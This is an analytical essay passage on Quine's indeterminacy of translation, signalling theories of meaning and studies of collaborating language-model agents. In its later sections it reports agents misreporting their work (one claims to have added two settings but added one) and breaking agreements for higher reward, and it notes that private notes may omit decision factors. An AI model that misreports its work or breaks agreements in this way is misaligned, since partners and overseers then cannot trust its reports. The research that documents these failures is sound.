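Some rival translations fit every possible scene. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist studying a language unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there isn't.

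The speaker would give the same answers if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and one of its stages, and pointing at any of these means pointing at the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, since a rabbit's ear and foot are different parts of the same rabbit. But the linguist would first have to translate "the same as". If that could mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers would again fit both translations. Quine concluded that linguists could write incompatible translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. He also drew the stronger conclusion that there is no further fact about which manual is right.

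In practice, linguists choose "rabbit" because they assume that other people divide the world up much as they do. The agents that could communicate about noise showed that this assumption is risky for neural networks. Ohmer and colleagues trained agents to represent objects of the same color, size or shape as more alike than usual, and found that these biases affected which categories the agents' signals expressed.

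In the sender-receiver theories of Lewis and Skyrms, which offer a reply to Quine, a signal gets its content from how it coordinates what one agent sees with what another does. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish two kinds of content. One is the information in the signal, meaning the states that are more likely given the signal. The other is its success condition, the state in which acting on the signal works. The two usually coincide, but they can differ. If an animal's eyes send the same signal for flies and specks, the signal carries the information "fly or speck", but snapping succeeds only if there is a fly.

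In the training scenes with the two objects, "zo" carries the information that the target is red and, equally, that it is on the left. The success condition may be more specific. If the objects were fruit and only the red ones were ripe, picking the target would be rewarded because it was red, even if the receiver had learned to choose by position.

The signal could also be a description ("the light is red") or an instruction ("press left"). According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith, Lewis distinguishes the two by which agent has more discretion. The signal is more like a description if the receiver can choose among several responses and the sender can't choose among signals, and more like an instruction if the reverse is true. A and B both follow fixed rules, so "zo" is as much a description as an instruction.

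This is only a partial reply to Quine. Anything that works for catching a rabbit also works for catching its undetached parts, so coordination doesn't favor translating a signal as "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit parts". Planer and Godfrey-Smith follow Lewis in holding that we can fully explain meaning by describing the agents' rules, what those rules achieve and why they exist. They don't try to find a single correct translation. Their view concedes a lot to Quine, but it still allows signals to have conventional content, since the agents could have used "ku" where they use "zo".

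### Does success require a shared meaning?

Meanings are hard to pin down, but Hernández-Conde argues in *An Expectation-Based View of Human Communication* that they don't need to match for communication to succeed. A speaker can't look into a hearer's mind but knows what response to expect and can see how the hearer behaves. Communication succeeds if the hearer responds in a way the speaker expected and neither person ends the exchange thinking that it has failed. Even an order that the hearer refuses can be successful communication if the speaker expected the refusal.

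The advantage of this criterion is that the people involved can apply it themselves. But it would count Bassok's call to the travel agent as a success, since he expected to hear "OK" and did, even though the agent had his name wrong. Hernández-Conde allows that evaluating an exchange over a longer period can change the verdict, so the arrival of the ticket might turn the success into a failure. If a speaker can't expect any response, as with a letter of apology to a lost friend, communication takes place but is neither successful nor unsuccessful. The same would be true of every exchange between agents that learn without feedback, even though an observer can count how often they understand each other.

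The opposing view requires the hearer to arrive at the right thought. Valente, in *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs*, starts from the simplest version, which only requires the hearer's thought to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the speaker's. A story by Brian Loar (1976) shows why that isn't enough. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is being interviewed on television, but neither realizes it is him. Smith says that "that man" is a stockbroker, meaning the man on television, but Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones has the right person in mind but has misunderstood Smith.

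Valente therefore accepts a further condition from Ray Buchanan (2014), that the hearer must reach the thought by recognizing what the speaker intended. In Buchanan's example, for religious reasons Smith isn't allowed to speak, so he draws a mountain to suggest seeing the film *Flat-top Mountain*. Jones mistakes the drawing for a cowboy hat. Because the film is a western, he still concludes that Smith wants to see it, but he is right only by luck.

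A sender that goes by color and a receiver that goes by position are in the same situation as Smith and Jones. In every training scene they pick out the same object, the sender as the red thing and the receiver as the thing on the left. They meet the requirement of a common referent, and each point they earn is the outcome their training led them to expect. Small networks may have no intentions to recognize, but an observer can replace Buchanan's condition with a test of whether both agents would still pick the same object if the red thing were not on the left.

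### Where new scenes stop helping

An observer can use new scenes to distinguish between interpretations that predict different behavior, such as "red" and "left", or "beaver" and "brown", but only if the observer has thought of them. Any finite set of scenes also fits odder rules, such as "red for the first million rounds and left after that". The observer can test any one of these rules but not all of them, and has to rely on simplicity, or on what is known about how the agents learn, to dismiss the rest.

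Showing the animal a speck on its own would confirm that its eyes send the same signal for specks and flies. The test wouldn't settle whether the signal means "fly" or "fly or speck", because people who disagree about the meaning already agree on what the animal will do. A similar test can't even be set up for a rabbit and its undetached parts, because any scene that contains one also contains the other.

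Experiments can't settle the dispute about communicative success either. Hernández-Conde and Valente could agree on everything that Smith and Jones said, thought and did, and still disagree about whether Smith and Jones had communicated successfully. An observer can report the facts without taking a side: "In training, the receiver always picked the target. When we moved the red object to the right, the sender still sent 'zo' for it, and the receiver picked the green one."

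## Judging language-model agents that talk in ordinary language

Language-model agents can talk to each other in English, so an observer can read their messages without translating them, but the agents can still misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes two copies of Grok 3 that had to find a route through a maze. Each had a map with about half the squares hidden, and they referred to squares by pairs of numbers. The first agent put the row first, and the second put the column first. Neither mentioned the order it was using, and the start and the goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), looked the same either way.

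The second agent's map showed a wall in row 2, column 1, which it reported as (1,2). The first agent read (1,2) as row 1, column 2, which was clear on its own map. It accepted the report anyway, "even though it appears as a path on mine". It then supported a move to (2,1), the wall's actual position, which it had wrongly listed as clear.

Like A and B, these agents used the same signals in opposite ways, but they had evidence of the problem that A and B lacked, because a square can't be both clear and a wall. The first agent noticed the contradiction and resolved it by trusting its partner.

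### Comparisons to make before reading the transcript

An observer who starts with the transcript of a failure can easily blame whichever message looks worst. It is safer to find out first how much the result depends on communication. Five scores help:

1. **One agent with all the information.** If it fails, the task may be too hard for the model, and a team's failure says little about communication.
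2. **One agent with the information in separate pieces,** such as two half-empty maps. A low score here means that combining the pieces is difficult even without a partner.
3. **A team that can't exchange messages.** This is the floor.
4. **A team in which both agents have all the information.** They don't need to exchange facts, but they still have to agree on a plan and carry it out.
5. **The ordinary team,** in which each agent has its own information and can talk.

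Four recent studies made some of these comparisons. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gave two agents different information about a puzzle. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had two agents add different features to the same software. Davidson and colleagues used mazes, and *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) had agents divide a shared pool of resources.

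| Study | One agent, all information | One agent, separate pieces | Team without messages | Team, all information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadet and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Khatua and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Davidson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | For one pair of models |

All four can therefore show whether a model lacks the skill for the task, but they are less able to show which part of working together causes the trouble.

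### A puzzle with six kinds of feedback

In the study by Cadet and colleagues, two agents, Alice and Bob, must work out a row of colored shapes. Alice knows which shape is in each position but not the colors, and Bob knows the color of each shape but not the order. Each agent edits a private draft of the solution, and the pair succeeds when both drafts are right. In each turn, Alice acts first and Bob second, each sending a message and editing its draft. With five shapes, the limit was ten turns. An efficient pair needs only two, because each agent can tell the other everything it knows.

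The researchers tested seven models on 30 five-shape puzzles with each kind of feedback. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0, both from 2025, solved every puzzle in every condition. Two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 11B, solved none. The results for the other three depended on the feedback:

| What the agents learn after each turn | Best silent pair | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
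| Nothing | 0.07% | 53% | 43% | 67% |
| Whether their own part is right | 0.7% | 93% | 47% | 73% |
| Which of their own positions are wrong | 100% | 100% | 63% | 87% |
| Whether both parts are right | 0.07% | 90% | 40% | 73% |
| Whether each part is right | 0.7% | 90% | 80% | 83% |
| Which positions are wrong in each part | 100% | 97% | 57% | 37% |

The column for silent pairs, which is not from the study, gives the best success rate for agents that exchange no messages but know which five colors are in use. Alice can assign the colors in 120 ways and Bob can order the shapes in 120 ways, for 14,400 combinations. In ten turns they can try ten of these, or 0.07%.

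If each agent learns when its own part is right, it can stop there. Each then has a 10 in 120 chance of finishing in time, and the chance that both do is (1/12)², or 0.7%. If each agent instead learns which positions are wrong, it can replace each wrong entry with the next one on a fixed list. Every position is then right after at most five turns, so a silent pair using this method would never fail.

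So a higher score can be weaker evidence of communication. GPT-4o scored 43% without feedback, and that success must come almost entirely from the messages, since silent agents would practically never succeed. It scored 63% when given a list of its own errors, but that result could in principle come from trial and error.

The shortest puzzles are an even clearer case. With three shapes, each agent has only six possible arrangements, and the limit was six turns. In one condition, agents learned whether each part was right, so each agent could try all six arrangements and the pair could solve every puzzle without communicating. GPT-4o solved only 60% of the puzzles in that condition, and Claude 3.5 solved 50%. Cadet and colleagues blame miscommunication under a tight limit, which may be correct.

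The game ends as soon as both parts are right, so while it continues, feedback about whether they are right can only show the agents that they haven't finished. Yet GPT-OSS-120B solved 27 of the 30 puzzles with this feedback and only 16 without any. Its agents may sometimes have treated an unfinished draft as final when they had no reminder.

Knowing about the partner's part seems to have helped GPT-4o. It solved 14 puzzles when each agent learned only about its own part and 24 when each learned about both. An agent that has finished its own draft has little reason to keep explaining unless it knows its partner is stuck. The study didn't include a condition in which agents learned only about their partner, which would have tested this directly.

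More feedback could also hurt performance. Claude 3.5 solved 26 of 30 puzzles when each agent learned its own errors, but only 11 when it learned its partner's as well. The second condition included all the information in the first, so missing information can't explain the drop. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the agents were confused by a list of errors in a draft they couldn't see. Smaller differences in the table mean little with only 30 puzzles per condition, since GPT-4o's rise from 43% to 47%, for instance, is a difference of one puzzle.

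The solo test rules out the explanation that the models scored zero because they could not solve the puzzles. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved every five-shape puzzle when one agent had all the information, and Llama 3.2 11B solved 80%. In pairs, both models tended to ignore their partner's messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo often left its draft unchanged, while Llama changed each position more than four times on average.

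Instructions can also cause a failure that looks like poor communication. In an early version of the experiment, some agents didn't share their information. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents assumed their partner could see their edits, so they added a statement that the partner would see only the messages.

### Able alone, unsuccessful together

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from 2025 or earlier on six-by-six mazes. About half were nearly perfect when one agent had the whole map. About a third did clearly worse when a single agent got the same map in two half-empty copies. Almost all did worse still when two agents running the same model had one copy each and had to agree on every move.

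| Two agents of the same model | Mazes solved | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 0.90 |
| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.48 |
| Grok 3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% | 0.39 |

The study mostly reports progress, which is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance that remains from the agents' last valid position. Agents that stop two steps short in an eight-step maze score 0.75. GPT-4.1 mini's pairs solved only one maze in a hundred, even though their progress score of 0.39 suggests partial success. Progress also needs its own baseline, because agents can get closer to the goal by luck. An observer could estimate this baseline by giving a single agent half a map and no partner.

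The solo run with two half-empty maps is a useful control, since it separates the difficulty of combining maps from the difficulty of talking about them. But the pairs had other disadvantages. A solo agent could review its whole route after proposing it, whereas a pair committed to each move as soon as both agents agreed, and a step into a wall ended the game. Testing pairs in which both agents see the whole map would show how much of the gap comes from these rules.

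The best evidence that communication was a problem comes from an experiment that changed only the opening. The stronger model o3 sent the first message, and an agent of the weaker model then took over. When o3 wrote the message, it had seen only its own half of the map, so it couldn't give away the route. Its message still substantially improved the results of both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the example Davidson and colleagues print, o3 lists every square it can see and states that the row comes first, that counting starts at 0 and that (0,0) is the top left corner. Stating these conventions would have prevented the mix-up between the two Grok agents.

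Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini solved 52% of the mazes when o3 spoke first and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini opened the conversation, o3, the stronger model, tended to copy its step-by-step approach instead of establishing a common map.

Khatua and colleagues found a large gap on 652 more realistic tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Two agents each add one feature in their own copy of the code, and the two features usually affect the same parts of the code. A program then merges the two versions and tests whether both features work. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

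| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Across all five models, the number of successes fell from 1,039 to 558 when two agents divided the work, a drop of 46%. (The paper's abstract gives 30%, which doesn't match these counts.) In a smaller test with 46 tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

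The same models did much better alone, so a lack of coding skill can't explain this gap. But the gap reflects more than communication, because the solo agent could see all of its own code, while each team member learned about its partner's changes only through messages. Testing a team in which both agents could read both feature descriptions would show whether they failed to exchange the requirements or failed to fit their code together.

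GPT-5 had almost no trouble with the puzzle or the maze, and Davidson and colleagues traced even its failed six-by-six mazes to a fault in the scoring. In the software tasks, however, its successes fell by about two-fifths. The claim that language models in general can't collaborate is therefore too strong, even for models from 2025. These puzzles and mazes are also too easy to show whether later models communicate better than GPT-5.

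### When messages help

The most surprising result in the study by Khatua and colleagues is in the last column of the software table. Agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on communication, yet teams that couldn't send messages did about as well. The study could have missed a small benefit, but the messages clearly didn't close the gap between teams and a single agent.

Messages did make agents better at staying out of each other's way, so their changes were less likely to conflict. With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. But when an ordinary merge failed, the evaluation program tried again by keeping both agents' changes. This recovered more work from teams that couldn't talk, and after a final clean-up the two rates were the same. If the researchers had stopped at the first merge, they would have concluded that messages helped.

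One failure shows what the conversations lacked. Two agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups, one by adding an option to treat capital and small letters as different, and the other by adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words and agreed in detail about who would edit which lines. The first agent intended its option to be off by default, but the second later reported it as on. Neither noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

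Khatua and colleagues describe this as success in spatial coordination and failure in semantic coordination, because the agents agreed on where to write code but not on what it should do. They also found that conflicts were less common when an agent's first message contained a plan (29.4%, compared with 51.5% when it did not). This is a correlation, and planning may not be the cause, since agents may plan first in tasks that are easier to divide.

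In the resource game, by contrast, messages made a very large difference. Yao and colleagues gave each agent private projects that needed particular amounts of materials such as wood and stone. Each agent could send up to five messages before both decided, at the same time, what to buy. If their combined requests exceeded the supply of any material, neither earned anything. Each game had four rounds. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

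The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve on its own with full information, so 100% of the best joint reward is a reasonable ceiling. The gain in the last column is calculated from their results, using the silent pairs as the floor.

| Conflict between the agents' goals | Without messages | With messages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.0% | 63.2% | 0.55 |
| Medium | 29.0% | 75.3% | 0.65 |
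| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 0.70 |

These gains are probably overstated, because the silent agents played badly. When conflict was high, they asked for too much in 78% of rounds and earned nothing in those rounds. A rule of never taking more than half of any material would have prevented all of these failures. The agents' earnings under that rule would have depended on their projects, but the floor would almost certainly have been higher than 18%.

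Agreeing by message guarantees less in the software tasks than in the resource game. Two agents in the resource game can't exceed the supply if they agree on quantities and keep to them, but agents that agree about line numbers in the software tasks may still write code that doesn't work together.

Models from different companies also worked together surprisingly well. When conflict was high, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8% of the best joint reward, while Sonnet reached 63.7% and GPT-5 mini 68.2% when each was paired with a copy of itself. By contrast, the agents that invented their own conventions for Hanabi did far worse with strangers than with familiar partners. Language models start with a common language, so a partner from another company is less unfamiliar to them. In the mazes, however, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself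 than with the other.

### Understanding a plan and keeping to it

An agent may understand an agreement and still break it. To find out whether missing information was the main problem, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games in which Qwen 3.5 Flash was paired with GPT-5 mini and both agents could see all the projects from the start.

With full information, the pair's reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best possible, and the agents made excessive requests less often. A model that judged the transcripts found mistaken ideas about the partner's situation in 1.0% of rounds, down from 37.5%. But the pair reached the best joint plan no more often than before (50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9%), and agents abandoned agreements almost as often (13.8% of rounds, compared with 14.8%).

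The agents also became more likely to repeat a plan after a round that had gone reasonably well but could have gone better. They made exactly the same purchases again after 46.7% of such rounds, up from 23.1%. They had all the facts they needed to improve the plan, so a lack of information can't explain why they kept it.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is forming a joint plan, committing to it and carrying it out. They regard this as part of "grounding", the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough. This is a broad use of the term, because an agent that knows what it promised to buy and buys something else has not misunderstood its partner, although the partner may now be wrong about what the agent will do.

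The incentives make deliberate betrayal a real possibility. The researchers describe conflict by the ratio M/C, where M is the highest joint reward and C is the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the whole supply to itself. Both agents could earn the same amount V alone, so C = 2V. In the high-conflict games M/C was about 0.5, which gives:

M = 0.5 × 2V = V

The best joint result is therefore no better than what one agent could earn by getting everything it wants while the other gets nothing. An agent that agrees to such a plan and ends up with the lower reward has an obvious reason to abandon it. Taking turns over the four rounds would have been fair, but the agents alternated the higher reward throughout the game in only 2.2% of cases. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that separating misunderstanding from rational defection remains for future work.

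### What agents claim and what they do

Agents often state that they agree or have finished, and an observer should compare these statements with other records. Cadet and colleagues print an exchange in which Bob lists the five shapes and asks Alice to confirm the order. Alice thanks Bob for confirming it and asks for the colors. Bob had only recited the shapes in the shuffled order of its own clues, and its draft was still wrong, though the exchange reads like progress. Alice already had a complete draft when it asked for the colors.

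The drafts are better evidence of what the agents understood. After every turn, an observer can check whether each draft is correct, whether the two drafts agree, and whether a message from one agent leads the other to make a correction. The agents don't have to describe their own understanding.

In the software tasks, an agent can report work it hasn't done. One announced, with a check mark, that it had added two new settings to a function, but the merged code contained only one. Its partner couldn't see the code to check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should back up such reports with something their partner can use, like the exact line that defines the function.

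Yao and colleagues could also read private notes that each agent wrote before acting. The model judge found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much. Reading some of these rounds by hand, the researchers noticed two patterns. In one, an agent proposed a division, then worked out its purchases from scratch without mentioning the proposal in its notes. In the other, an agent's proposal was accepted, but the agent switched to a different plan once it noticed that it could earn a higher reward. The messages and purchases could be identical in both cases, so a reader needs the notes to tell the cases apart. Even then, a model may leave out of its notes something that affected its decision.

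An observer can also question a copy of a language-model agent. Suppose the supply is 10 units of stone, and agents A and B seem to agree that A will buy 6 and B will buy 4. Just before the decision, the observer copies B's conversation and asks the copy how much B agreed to buy and how much A will buy. The real B never sees the question, so it doesn't affect the game.

| The copy's answer about B's share | What B then buys | Most likely explanation |
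|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | B understood the plan and kept to it |
| 6 | 6 | B misunderstood the plan |
| 4 | 6 | B could recall the plan but didn't follow it |

The last result could still mean either that B forgot the agreement when it calculated its purchase or that B decided to break the agreement. The observer could remind a second copy of B about the agreement before it buys. If the copy then buys 4, forgetting is the better explanation, although a reminder might also persuade a reluctant agent to keep its promise.

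### Agreement between judges

Someone has to read the transcripts, and with thousands of conversations that is usually another language model. Researchers can check such a judge by having people label some of the same conversations. The simplest measure is the share of labels that match, but this can be high by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck in the same way as the communicative gain:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

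Yao and colleagues compared their model judge with human labels for 40 rounds. Kappa was 0.30 for whether the agents had recovered from a misunderstanding and about 0.40 or higher for every other label. Suppose the human and the model each find a broken agreement in 17% of rounds. They would agree in 72% of rounds by chance, because both would usually find none. A kappa of 0.40 then means that they agree in 83% of rounds, but that when one finds a broken agreement, the other confirms it only about half the time.

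The label percentages in that study are therefore rough. The researchers sensibly treat them as exploratory and base their main conclusions on purchases and rewards. A judge with a kappa near 0.40 could still detect the fall in mistaken ideas from 37.5% to 1.0%, but not a change of one percentage point in broken agreements.

Khatua and colleagues report much better agreement. People independently labeled 50 failed runs and gave the same label as GPT-5 in 48 of them (96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 99%). GPT-5 had to support its labels with evidence from the conversation, the code and the test results. If the conversation contained no explicit evidence of a coordination failure, it had to classify the failure as a coding problem. These requirements probably made its labels more consistent, but they could also make it miss coordination failures that left no trace in the messages.

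The labels describe symptoms, such as duplicated work or an unanswered question. To find the underlying causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs themselves. They attributed 42% to an agent's wrong expectations about its partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. With only 50 runs, the 95% intervals are about 29% to 56% for the most common cause and 16% to 40% for the least common, so the order of the causes is uncertain.

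Two model judges can also agree more closely about facts than about interpretations. Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for disagreements in the maze conversations. The judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.70 for disagreements about facts, such as whether a square was a wall, but 0.48 for disagreements about strategy or the meaning of coordinates. The second kind is closer to what an observer of communication wants to know.

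The choice of judge can change the size of a result without changing its direction. Davidson and colleagues gave each conversation a grounding score. Each agent could earn one point for establishing the start and goal, another for sharing its map and a third for merging the two maps. The pair could earn up to two more for reconciling the maps early, and the researchers divided the total by eight. Across 53 pairings of models, the average score correlated with progress in the maze at 0.69.

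They then estimated how much of this relationship came from better planning, since agents with a common map can plan further ahead. The estimated effect through planning was 0.12 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and about 0.04 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both estimates were positive, but an observer using only one judge couldn't have known how much the size depended on the choice of judge. Even when two models agree, they may both be making the same errors, so some human labels are still necessary.

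Even extracting the final answer can require judgment. In the mazes, GPT-4.1 read the agreed route from the transcript, and a program tested it under many possible coordinate systems and used the most favorable interpretation. This avoids penalizing agents for an unusual convention, but it could also give credit for a route that the agents understood differently. Errors also made some scores too low. GPT-5 lost points for using a coordinate system that the program didn't recognize, and some pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents lost points for splitting up to explore the maze.

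Human judges can have these problems too, because they only overhear the conversation. They should therefore see the agents' private information and the outcome when available, and label some conversations without knowing which model or condition produced them.

### Agents outside the laboratory

Someone observing agents already at work can rarely give one agent all the information or cut off its messages. The number of messages is easiest to record, but, as with the software teams, it isn't enough on its own to show that the messages made a difference.

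When agents on a message board act alike after a post, that is weak evidence that the post influenced them, because agents with the same model and instructions may do the same thing without reading each other's posts. An observer could look in an agent's later actions for a detail it could have learned only from a particular post, such as an arbitrary name or number. It would be better still to compare agents that received the post with similar agents that didn't, ideally where a delay or a fault in delivery determined by accident which ones received it.
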